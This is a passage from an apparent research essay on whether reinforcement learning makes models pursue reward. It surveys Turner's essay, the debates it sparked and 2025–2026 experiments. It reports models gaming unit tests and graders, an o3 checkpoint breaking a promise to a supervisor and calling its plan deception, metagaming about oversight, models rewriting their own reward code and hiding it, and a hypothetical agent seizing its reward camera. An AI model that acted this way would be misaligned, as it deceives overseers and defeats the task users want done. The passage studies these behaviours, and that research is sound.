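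Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about what selection explains, and their dispute shows why this difference matters. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagines a classroom where every child reads at third-grade level because the school admitted only children who could. The admission test explains why the room contains only such readers, but not why any particular child can read, which depends on how that child learned. Sober thinks natural selection similarly explains how common a trait is in a population, while inheritance and development explain why an individual has it.

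Karen Neander argued against Sober, in *What Does Natural Selection Explain?* (1988) and later papers, that selection helps explain how new traits come about as well as which ones survive. A complex organ evolves over many steps, and selection at one step affects which variations can arise at the next. Suppose that improving a simple eye further requires a mutation that occurs once in a million births. If selection has spread the simple eye from a thousand births to ten million, the expected number of such mutations among animals with the simple eye rises from 0.001 to 10. Sober maintained that an individual's own traits are still explained by its ancestry and development rather than by selection.

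Gradient descent is more like teaching a child in the classroom than like Ringer's kennel, because the same network exists before and after the update. In the three-weight example of the previous section, one update raised the network's probability of apologising to novices from 10% to about 40%. The reward helps explain that change in that individual network, and one need not side with Neander to say so. If reinforcement learning worked as the kennel does, Sober's objection would apply, and the reward would explain why the company ended up with a network that apologises, but not why that network apologises. The objection does apply when a company trains five versions of a model and releases the one with the highest test score. The score then explains which version users meet, but that version's habits come from its own training.

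Explaining how a network got a trait is different from identifying a goal, but the philosopher Patrick Butlin connects the two in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not. Both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which satisfies the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, but Butlin thinks agency requires more. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's effects on later inputs, so it produces systems that exploit those effects to do well over a whole episode, whereas supervised learning only improves the response to each input separately.

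If Butlin is right, a system's reward history can be evidence that it has goals, but that history may fit several descriptions of what the goals are. A robot that learned to steer through a maze makes use of the effects of its moves, and its history fits both the goal of reaching the exit and the goal of getting reward. The same problem arises in biology. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which helped them survive because those things were mostly flies, and flies are food. We can't tell from that history alone whether a frog aims at flies, at food or at small dark things.

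### Systems that use reward when they act

Turner first argues that reward acts through the gradient update, but some systems also use reward when choosing an action.

AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, has a network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations and favours moves with a high average estimated result. When a line of the search reaches the end of a game, the program uses the rules to determine the actual result, which is also the reward. It therefore still uses part of the reward function after training. The more it searches, the more actual results enter its averages and correct the network's errors. Go programs of this kind will even give up territory to make a narrow win safer, as one would expect if they pursue winning, which the reward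 measures, rather than a rough sign of it such as territory.

A defender of Turner can point out that in any real game, the search stops long before covering every continuation, so the program depends mostly on learned estimates. Those estimates may be wrong in unusual positions, and search reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Turner's pizza test also can't separate reward from winning in Go, because no legal move changes the reward without changing who wins.

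MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, doesn't receive the rules for its search. It learns to predict the reward of each imagined step and scores a plan of n steps by

r̂₁ + γ r̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r̂ₙ + γⁿ v̂

where the hats mark predictions and v̂ is the predicted value of everything after the last step. Such a planner does search for reward, or more exactly for predicted reward. Suppose Turner's robot planned this way. If its model had learned to predict reward from the sight of trash in the can, it would keep tidying after someone cut the button's wire, until its model learned otherwise. If its model had learned to predict reward from button presses, it would go for the button. Both models would have made correct predictions throughout training. Even with an explicit planner, then, knowing the algorithm isn't enough to know which of the two the robot will choose.

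Turner wrote in 2022 that his main lessons probably held for planners too, though he expected the set-up to affect which values develop. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

That restriction doesn't exclude every exception. Imagine a network with no inputs that chooses between two levers. If only the left one gives a reward in training, the network learns to pull left, and it will still pull left after the experimenters fix its weights and swap the rewards. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang and colleagues (2016) used a policy-gradient method to train a network with a memory on many similar problems, and gave it its previous action and reward as inputs. With its weights fixed, the trained network could still adapt to a new problem, because it had learned to adjust its choices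 to the rewards it observed. On these problems, the policy does pursue the reward number, and it learned to do so from an algorithm that Turner's note covers. Language-model agents often receive similar information. For example, an agent that runs a test suite may read that three tests failed, which is close to seeing its score.

However, a network can take reward as an input without wanting more of it. *Decision Transformer* (2021) describes a network trained on recorded episodes to predict the next action from what has happened so far and the total reward still to come. An engineer enters the total she wants, and the network produces actions of the kind that went with such totals in the recordings. The totals achieved track the totals requested. A high reward is therefore the goal only when the engineer asks for one, and if she asks for a poor score, she tends to get it.

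### When aiming at the score pays

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training on human feedback, objected in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to favour the strategy of seeking reward over time.

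Suppose a model trains on 100 programming tasks, three of which have faulty tests. A policy that solves each task as described passes 97, while one that works out what the tests will accept passes all 100. If two of eight answers to a faulty task pass its tests, GRPO reinforces those two and makes the six correct ones less likely. Turner's point about red objects is no longer persuasive here, because doing the task doesn't always bring reward, and only the reward itself correlates perfectly with reward.

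The updates from the three tasks could nonetheless strengthen narrow habits, such as looking for a test file and copying the expected answers, or distrusting one particular kind of instruction. Neither habit requires a general interest in scores. Christiano's prediction depends on a general strategy doing better than a collection of such habits. In its favour, Turner himself mentioned that if training covers mazes, sonnets and much else, each kind of task strengthens only its own skills, while all of them could strengthen a computation concerned with reward. But he replied that the same updates strengthen the rewarded activities just as much, so the reward-directed strategy is only one of those consistent with the training.

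Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, objected that no sensible agent tries everything, and that this affects what it learns. Christiano answered that incomplete exploration would lead an agent to value the task instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Byrnes replied with a case in which the match is temporary. Reward may coincide with finishing the task in the first examples an agent meets. The agent may then come to like finishing tasks, reward, or both, and he thinks it is hard to predict which. If it comes to like finishing tasks and later becomes clever enough to understand its own training, it may avoid situations that would change what it likes. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, doubted that a trained agent would stay so cautious, because complicated environments tend to reward the habit of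 trying new things.

People also disagree about how the first reward-directed action could arise. Wei Dai proposed that an agent might notice a number in its input, find that its own behaviour affects the number and consider trying to raise it. Even if the agent decided not to, he suggested, the training algorithm would adjust it towards trying. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, replied that the algorithm can't do this if the agent never tries the option, because no gradient then points towards it.

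The two-weight network supports a position between theirs. A reward-directed route could gain strength without having produced any action beforehand, as the unused weight did, but only if its input was active. That means some part of the network must represent reward, or something closely tied to it, at a moment when acting on that representation would have made the action the network took more likely.

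### Two targets and a box

Much of this argument concerns the word "agent", which in reinforcement learning can mean the trained policy or the whole learning system. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, proposed in the same discussion to speak separately of the algorithm's and the policy's optimization targets, and to avoid speaking of the agent's. The algorithm's target is expected reward, as the gradient formula shows. The policy's target, if it has one, is whatever its computations steer towards. Ngo predicted that most researchers in the field would answer sensibly if asked about the two separately. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk pointed out that their *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) had already made this distinction, calling the algorithm's target the base objective and the policy's target the mesa-objective. Turner disliked calling reward an objective at all, but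 his distinction is essentially the same.

The proposal helps in reading *Reward is enough* (2021), in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton suggest that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. One of their examples is a squirrel rewarded for avoiding hunger. To do well, it has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. The hypothesis concerns which abilities the pursuit of a simple reward can produce in a rich environment, so it is consistent with a squirrel that wants nuts and has no interest in its own reward signal. Turner first cited the paper as a sign that the field misunderstood reward, but he checked it again and conceded that he had misread part of it.

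In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne do make a claim about what the agent pursues. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed: reward depends on the number on the box, or it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward then goes to 1, the agent has learned that controlling the camera's view is enough to get a high reward. The most reliable way to keep the reward high is then to make sure nobody ever takes the paper away.

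The paper lists several assumptions behind its argument. The agent can generate hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do, and it understands what it could gain and lose by learning more. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer, and it loses little by running the experiment with the sheet of paper. The conclusion is plausible for an agent that plans in order to get reward and is unsure where reward comes from. The purest example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined as a maximiser of reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he denies that practical reinforcement learning approaches AIXI as it improves.

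Cohen and colleagues don't show that updating a network's weights with rewards will produce an agent that plans for reward. A robot that cares about tidy rooms could carry out the experiment with the sheet of paper, learn exactly how the camera works and go back to tidying. Cohen and colleagues' conclusion requires the policy to have the same target as the algorithm, and Turner argues that this doesn't follow from the mathematics of training. Someone who relies on their conclusion has to support this step separately, either with an argument like Christiano's or by pointing to a system like MuZero that plans over predicted reward.

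### What Turner changed in 2025

By 2025, language models were regularly exploiting the tests that graded them, and people asked Turner whether this had refuted his essay. He replied on 19 December 2025 in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He traced the confusion to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that used "reward hacking" for two things. Specification gaming is finding an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Reward optimization is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Turner's 2022 prediction was about reward optimization, and he classed what people had observed in current models as almost entirely specification gaming.

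He made the same distinction in a comment, posted as TurnTrout, on a paper that had explained reward hacking by comparing models to people who already want money. He objected that reward initially changes a model without the model wanting it. He granted that the model in the paper was optimizing for something, such as passing the tests.

The boundary between gaming a specification and tampering with reward is clear for hard-coded answers and less clear elsewhere. Suppose a model has to make a program run faster, and it rewrites the timer so that every run takes zero seconds. This is specification gaming if the timer counts as something the grader reads, but reward tampering if the timer counts as part of the grader. Either way, the action does not show whether the model cares about the score or just about completing the task as measured.

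The 2025 essay also withdraws one of Turner's arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it developed early in training, when the agent wouldn't yet know that reward exists. People, after all, come to love their friends long before they hear about reward circuits in the brain. He had been picturing a robot that learns from nothing. A language model, by contrast, has already read a great deal about reward, and about AI systems that chase it, before its first reinforcement-learning update. Representations of reward can therefore be active from the beginning, and updates can strengthen actions that depend on them. Turner now has less confidence that this won't happen. (In 2022 he had written that he hadn't yet analysed the effect of pre-training.)

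He gave two more reasons for considering reward optimization more likely than he once had. Models may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems always want reward, and may act it out because they identify themselves as clever AI systems. It also now seemed easy to him to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he specified what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show that, across varied tasks, a trained system chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal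 itself, by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. This last condition is stricter than his 2022 definition, under which choosing reward over the task was enough. A model could fail to meet it and still choose its answers by predicting what the grader will reward.

If a model wrote in its reasoning that it should do something "to get higher reward", that would not settle whether it wants reward either. Turner lists several possible meanings. The model may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in the texts it was trained on. It may want reward as a means to something else, or value it for itself. He knew of no reliable way to tell from such reasoning alone which of these explained the model's action.

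## Experiments on whether models pursue their grader's approval

Turner's robot would behave the same in training whether it pursued tidiness or button presses. Similarly, a programming assistant whose code passes every test may be trying to solve the user's problem or to get the grader's approval. Further training on the same kind of task won't distinguish the two aims, because both earn the same rewards.

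An experimenter therefore needs a case in which the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. The easiest way to create one is to describe the conflict in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the same prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number.

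But a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI show a transcript in which a model sides with users because it expects graders to reward that choice. So a model that ignores the grader in the prompt may be trying to please the grader it thinks is running the test.

### Reasoning about graders

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but it may not reveal their motive. In one evaluation, a checkpoint of o3 (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) wrote that it had to choose its answers "to maximize final reward". This remark fits all four of Turner's possible meanings, from loose talk about doing well to valuing reward for itself. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, which suggests loose talk but doesn't exclude the other meanings. Telling them apart would require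 knowing what the model would do if it no longer believed there was a reward, which the remark doesn't show.

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported in March 2026, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, that o3 metagamed more often as its training went on. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in front of it. They took the word from tabletop games, where a player may choose a move using knowledge from outside the game.

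They studied reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. The model never said this on hard engineering problems, but metagaming in the broader sense increased there too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a scenario where the model could falsify a log of measurements, metagaming became steadily more frequent while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

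More reasoning about reward did not consistently lead to more misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model answered a survey privately and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. The reasoning of later checkpoints covered a wider range of hypotheses about what the environment rewarded, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya concluded that one can't read the reason for such actions directly from the chain of thought.

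A chain of thought that never mentions graders is just as hard to interpret. Between the end of that training stage and the released o3, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons or had stopped writing down the old ones. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. There is also evidence that models can represent graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that Anthropic ran on the activations of Claude Opus 4.8, which detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

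### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues' own experiment avoids these problems by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They also count a scoring program in an evaluation or a monitor in deployment as a grader. Under this definition, a model can score highly without being reward-seeking. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader.

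The researchers change the belief with synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of memos, articles and transcripts set in a world where some claim is true. The researchers train the model under study to predict this text, with the same kind of loss as in pre-training. One claim was that OpenAI's code graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to the longer for-loop. None of the documents depict an AI system adopting the preferred style, because the model might then imitate that system even if it was not pursuing graders' approval.

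Early attempts with one claim at a time failed. The researchers trained a version of a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European regulation requiring comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to serve users might learn that graders like comprehensions, infer that users like them too and start writing them. The researchers call this belief transfer.

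They therefore give each copy of the model two opposing claims. One copy learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want for-loops, and the other learns the reverse. Each claim gets about 4,600 documents, with the total length matched between the two sides. Both copies then write code for the same tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, they call the difference the grader gap:

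gap = R(grader wants f, opponent wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, opponent wants f)

Here f is the feature, such as comprehensions, and R is the share of responses that contain it. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its responses and the second in 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points. A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100, and one that always sides with the opponent has −100. If the gap is 0, the model may be ignoring both parties or giving them equal weight. The gap measures only the relative influence of these two parties, and an untested third party could matter more than either.

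When the researchers average over several features, they replace each rate R with its log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.4, and a rise from 89% to 99% counts as 2.5.

The documents set the grader's preferences against those of language model users, against those of OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, against the invented European law, which should matter little to a model writing code. Besides comprehensions, they covered single or double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. A model has little other reason to change such choices, so a consistent shift in one probably reflects whose preference it is following.

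### A check on models with known aims

A gap is useful only if it reflects what a model pursues. To check this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please graders had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over the user.

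On three other sets of tasks, the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership again behaved as expected, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version rather than to their method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so the training had to overcome that preference. When asked directly whom it served, the version trained to please users named users on 82% of questions, while the other two named their own targets on 99% and 94%.

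That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Before using the synthetic documents, the researchers had tested each version in unfamiliar scenarios where the parties disagreed. The version trained to please users acted for them in 72% of cases, about as often as the other two acted for the grader (67%) and the leadership (70%). By that test, its training had worked as well as theirs. However, the gap moved towards the user compared with the unmodified model, which suggests that changes in the gap are more reliable than its absolute size.

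### The gap during o3's training

The main experiment measures such a change. The researchers took four checkpoints from the capabilities stage of o3's training and made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, one for every combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever party the grader was paired with. In pairs without the grader, such as users and European law, the gap changed comparatively little.

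These control pairs rule out the explanation that the model just became more responsive to some authorities at random, but not the explanation that the early checkpoint already leaned towards the grader and later ones simply made more use of the documents. In that case, the lean would grow while evenly balanced pairs stayed near zero. Consistent with this, among the longest chains of thought on ten of the task sets, about 1% mentioned the documents' claims at the early checkpoint and 11% at the late one.

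To test this explanation, the researchers counted only responses whose reasoning recalled at least one party's preference and got none wrong. The grader's advantage over each opponent still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%. This is some evidence against the explanation, but the comparison relies on little data from early in training, because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of those ten task sets.

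The increase also varied between tasks. On short Python problems it was almost certain against every opponent. The probability that the grader had gained on the user was only 17% on tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma, and 66% on a set of more realistic programming exercises. The researchers don't know why. They also note that "grader" may be closer in meaning to programming than "user" is, so a better programmer would think of graders more readily. They could test this by using Python's official style guide as the grader's opponent, but have not yet done so.

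Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers ran a second experiment, this time on honesty. In the test scenario, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, based on about 300 runs per figure.

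| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The choice of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The difference was also small early and large late in a second scenario, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

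The late checkpoint had broken the promise at nearly the same rate before it learned anything from the documents, so we can't conclude from the 87% that they taught it to lie. The large change was in the other copy. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty lowered its rate to 9%, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than before the fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that so many documents about honesty made the model more honest in general.

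In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, works out what the grader would mark as a pass, and decides to finish the task. It calls its own plan deception. The researchers picked their transcripts by hand, so this one shows how a model can reason towards what the grader would approve, but not how often that happens.

These checkpoints come from one training run and had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. The researchers also assumed that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, and they did not compare the models broadly before and after fine-tuning. Chance differences between fine-tuning runs are a smaller worry. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the procedure and largely overlapping documents, the rates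 stayed within 6 points of each other.

Even a perfect version of this experiment could not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal from being trained away. Both models' behaviour follows their beliefs about the grader, so both would show the same gap. If they learned that the grader no longer had any power over them, the first would have reason to keep seeking approval, while the second could stop. Højmark and colleagues did not test this case.

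### Gaming tests and caring about graders

Christiano expected training to favour a general strategy of seeking reward. The main alternative was that a model learns separate narrow habits, such as copying expected answers from a test file. The contrastive method can help distinguish these possibilities, because a habit of tampering with tests should not change how a model writes lists.

Redwood Research had trained two models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with unit tests, and both learned to modify the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues, who had no part in that training, applied their method to these models. On short Python tasks, with comprehensions as the feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that games tests. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot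 AI, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The synthetic documents never mention tampering with tests. Redwood had already judged from the models' behaviour in training that gpt-oss-120b had gone further than Kimi K2.5 in learning to game tests.

The result supports Christiano's side of the argument, at least for gpt-oss-120b. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating made the model more responsive to a grader's wishes in general, including wishes about matters that had never affected its reward. But all the tests were coding tasks, like the training. The effect was small for Kimi K2.5, and its gaps were smaller or negative in the broken-promise scenario.

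Cheating earned those two models higher rewards during training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, asked whether the ordinary training of reasoning models also makes specification gaming more common. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model must summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the grading program checks only the format, so an invented summary passes. In another, the model is told that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

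They compared four pairs of open models, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1. In each pair, the second model was made by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning, in one case together with another training method. The second model gamed the settings more often in every pair, with a relative increase of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of this reflects ability rather than inclination, since the models without this training sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to game it.

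The increase outside coding suggests that the effect reaches beyond the kinds of task that dominate this training, but it doesn't show that the models were pursuing a score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell how much came from tricks that training had reinforced and how much from a general style of reasoning. When they told the models not to use the particular exploit, gaming became rarer in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate, and it nearly disappeared in a setting about sales quotas. A model pursuing the score regardless of what the user wanted would have had little reason to stop, unless it took the instruction as a hint about what the grader rewarded. The experiment can't exclude this, because it had no way to vary the model's belief about the grader separately from the instruction.

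### The evidence against Turner's conditions

Under Turner's conditions, a reward optimizer had to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time, come from standard training, and try to influence the reward signal itself.

Few of the 2026 experiments offer the choice that Turner describes. A program works equally well with single or double quotation marks, so a model can follow the grader's style preference without doing worse at the task. The 86-point gap is therefore not evidence of a preference for reward over the task, even though it exceeds 70.

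The honesty experiment comes closer. The copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty could earn reward by keeping its promise, but this left the task undone. The late checkpoint kept its promise in 91% of those runs. But the early checkpoint kept it in 76% of them, and in 60% even when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so much of this restraint may be unrelated to reward. Two scenarios about honesty are also a narrow basis for a claim about varied tasks. Højmark and colleagues report that two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in only 39% to 42% of transcripts on evaluations that described the grader in the prompt.

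In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' multiple-choice settings, a model chooses between a misaligned action with a high reward and an aligned action without one. This resembles Turner's choice, but it is a question about reward in a single format, and the model's answer may differ from what it would do during real work.

Of the conditions, o3 comes closest to meeting the one about standard training. Its capabilities training was a production run, and the synthetic documents described what the grader rewarded without instructing the model to comply. Redwood's models also learned through reinforcement learning, but on tasks where they could cheat and still pass the tests. For a separate, stronger prediction, Turner asks for further evidence that the behaviour does not come from stories about AI in the training text, such as a replication in a model that never read any. None of these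 experiments provides that evidence.

Attempts to influence the reward signal are much rarer in the published evidence. The best-known experiment on them, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), is also the earliest described here. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattering a user's political views and ending with changing a checklist so that it hid unfinished work. They then gave the model access to the code that computed its own reward, which it had never had in training. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%, and in 7 of those it also altered tests in a way that hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

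Turner counts the rarity of tampering in this experiment as evidence for his view, and a rate of 0.14% is far from a reliable preference. The comparison with the helpful model still suggests that rewarding milder forms of gaming can make tampering more likely. But Denison and colleagues designed their tasks to encourage gaming, so even a much higher rate of tampering could not have met the condition about standard training.

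Some of the newer experiments include borderline cases of models influencing the reward signal. Early and late o3 checkpoints looked for or opened the grader in up to a third of runs on evaluations designed to detect reward-seeking, but reading a grader doesn't change the reward. Redwood's Kimi K2.5 still edited test files in 13% of runs after the synthetic documents, which influences the signal only if the tests count as part of the grader. In a customer-service setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured whether models withheld the link to a rating form from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. A model that does this mildly influences the signal, because it improves its average rating by selecting who rates it.

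None of these systems meets all of Turner's conditions, so this evidence doesn't refute his prediction. But the late o3 checkpoint did decide whether to keep a promise based on its beliefs about the grader. A model could do this in every task, always producing what it believed the grader would reward, and still not qualify as a reward optimizer because it never interfered with the grader.

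## How a model's existing behaviour decides what a reward teaches

Both of Redwood's models learned to cheat on coding tests, but only one became much more responsive to graders' wishes in general. A reward function alone doesn't determine what a model learns, because it scores only the answers the model gives. Two models that start out behaving differently can therefore learn different things from the same reward function.

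To study how a model's existing behaviour affects what a reward teaches, researchers have made the reward uninformative, so that any improvement had to come from something else. They have also kept the labels correct and changed only the prompt that accompanied the answers.

### Coin tosses instead of grades

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. The reward was normally 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. They then replaced this rule with worse ones and measured the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

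| An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| it matches a common answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 |

The model improved even when it was rewarded for matching wrong labels. Many of these labels were close to the right ones, so the training may have reinforced reasoning that was mostly sound. The model also had to produce a clear final answer to match any label.

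The coin toss is harder to explain. It is independent of the answer, so every answer's advantage averages zero and the updates should cancel out, even if most of the model's answers are correct. Suppose six of eight answers are correct and the coin rewards four of the eight. On average, the update makes three correct answers and one wrong one more likely, and the same number of each less likely.

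The score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether the coin's probability of heads was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. When the probability was 0, all advantages were 0 and nothing changed.

By contrast, Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse under the uninformative reward rules. The OLMo models improved substantially only when the reward depended on correct answers.

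### The habit that spread

Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it. The model wrote a program, then wrote what the program would print, and continued from there. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short script, made up an output of 10.816653826391969, which was accurate, and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. During training with random rewards, the share of answers that used it rose gradually to 95.6%.

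This model was more accurate when it reasoned in code, with 60.9% of those answers correct compared with 28.0% of its answers without code. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% instead of 28.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, the increased use of code alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points, or roughly half of the actual gain. Other changes must have contributed the rest, and Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as one candidate.

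Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" also increased the habit, without any training. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model had no useful habit of this kind.

Suppressing the habit, by giving no reward to answers containing Python, stopped the rule about the answer box from helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the rule that rewarded wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500, and somewhat less well on harder tests. Code reasoning therefore explains only some of this model's gains.

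Whether a reward for correct answers makes a model write more or less Python depends on how the model behaved before training, so it can't be predicted from the reward function alone. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, initially used code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those were correct, compared with 61.5% of its answers in plain language. Rewarding correct answers made it use less code. On average across the rewards that changed its strategy, 93.9% of its improvement came from problems where it switched from code to plain language. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same reward at first increased the use of code, which later declined as the model got better at reasoning in words.

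### How clipping could turn noise into a direction

Random rewards favour no answer, so something else must explain why they strengthened one habit rather than another. Shao and colleagues suggested the clipping in GRPO, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved about 20% from its value when the model wrote the batch. With random rewards, the advantage is as likely to be positive as negative, and the effect of clipping depends on where the token's probability has got to:

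1. While the probability is within 20% of its old value, positive and negative advantages both count, and their pushes cancel on average.
2. If the probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping removes the upward pushes. The downward ones remain, so the token tends to fall back.
3. If it has fallen by more than 20%, clipping removes the downward pushes, so the token tends to recover.

Clipping favours tokens that already have a high probability, because a probability can't exceed 100%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts at 85%. Its upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, so the downward correction never applies. The upward correction still applies if the token falls below 68%. A token that starts at 50% has limits of 40% and 60% and can cross either of them, so its corrections roughly balance. With the usual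 setting, every token that starts above about 83% can be corrected upward but not downward. Over many updates, the model should become more certain of choices it already made with confidence.

Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards by removing it in three ways. In one set-up they switched it off in the software. In the other two they took only one gradient step per batch, so probabilities could not drift within a batch and trigger clipping. Random rewards raised the score by about 21 points with clipping, but produced no reliable improvement over 650 steps without it.

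However, some runs without clipping improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed. This is to be expected when updates cancel out only on average, because they can still move the model far from its starting point in a single run. A habit that drifts close to 100% will then tend to stay there, because the model rarely produces an alternative for the reward to reinforce. Random drift might therefore explain some of the improvements even without a bias from clipping.

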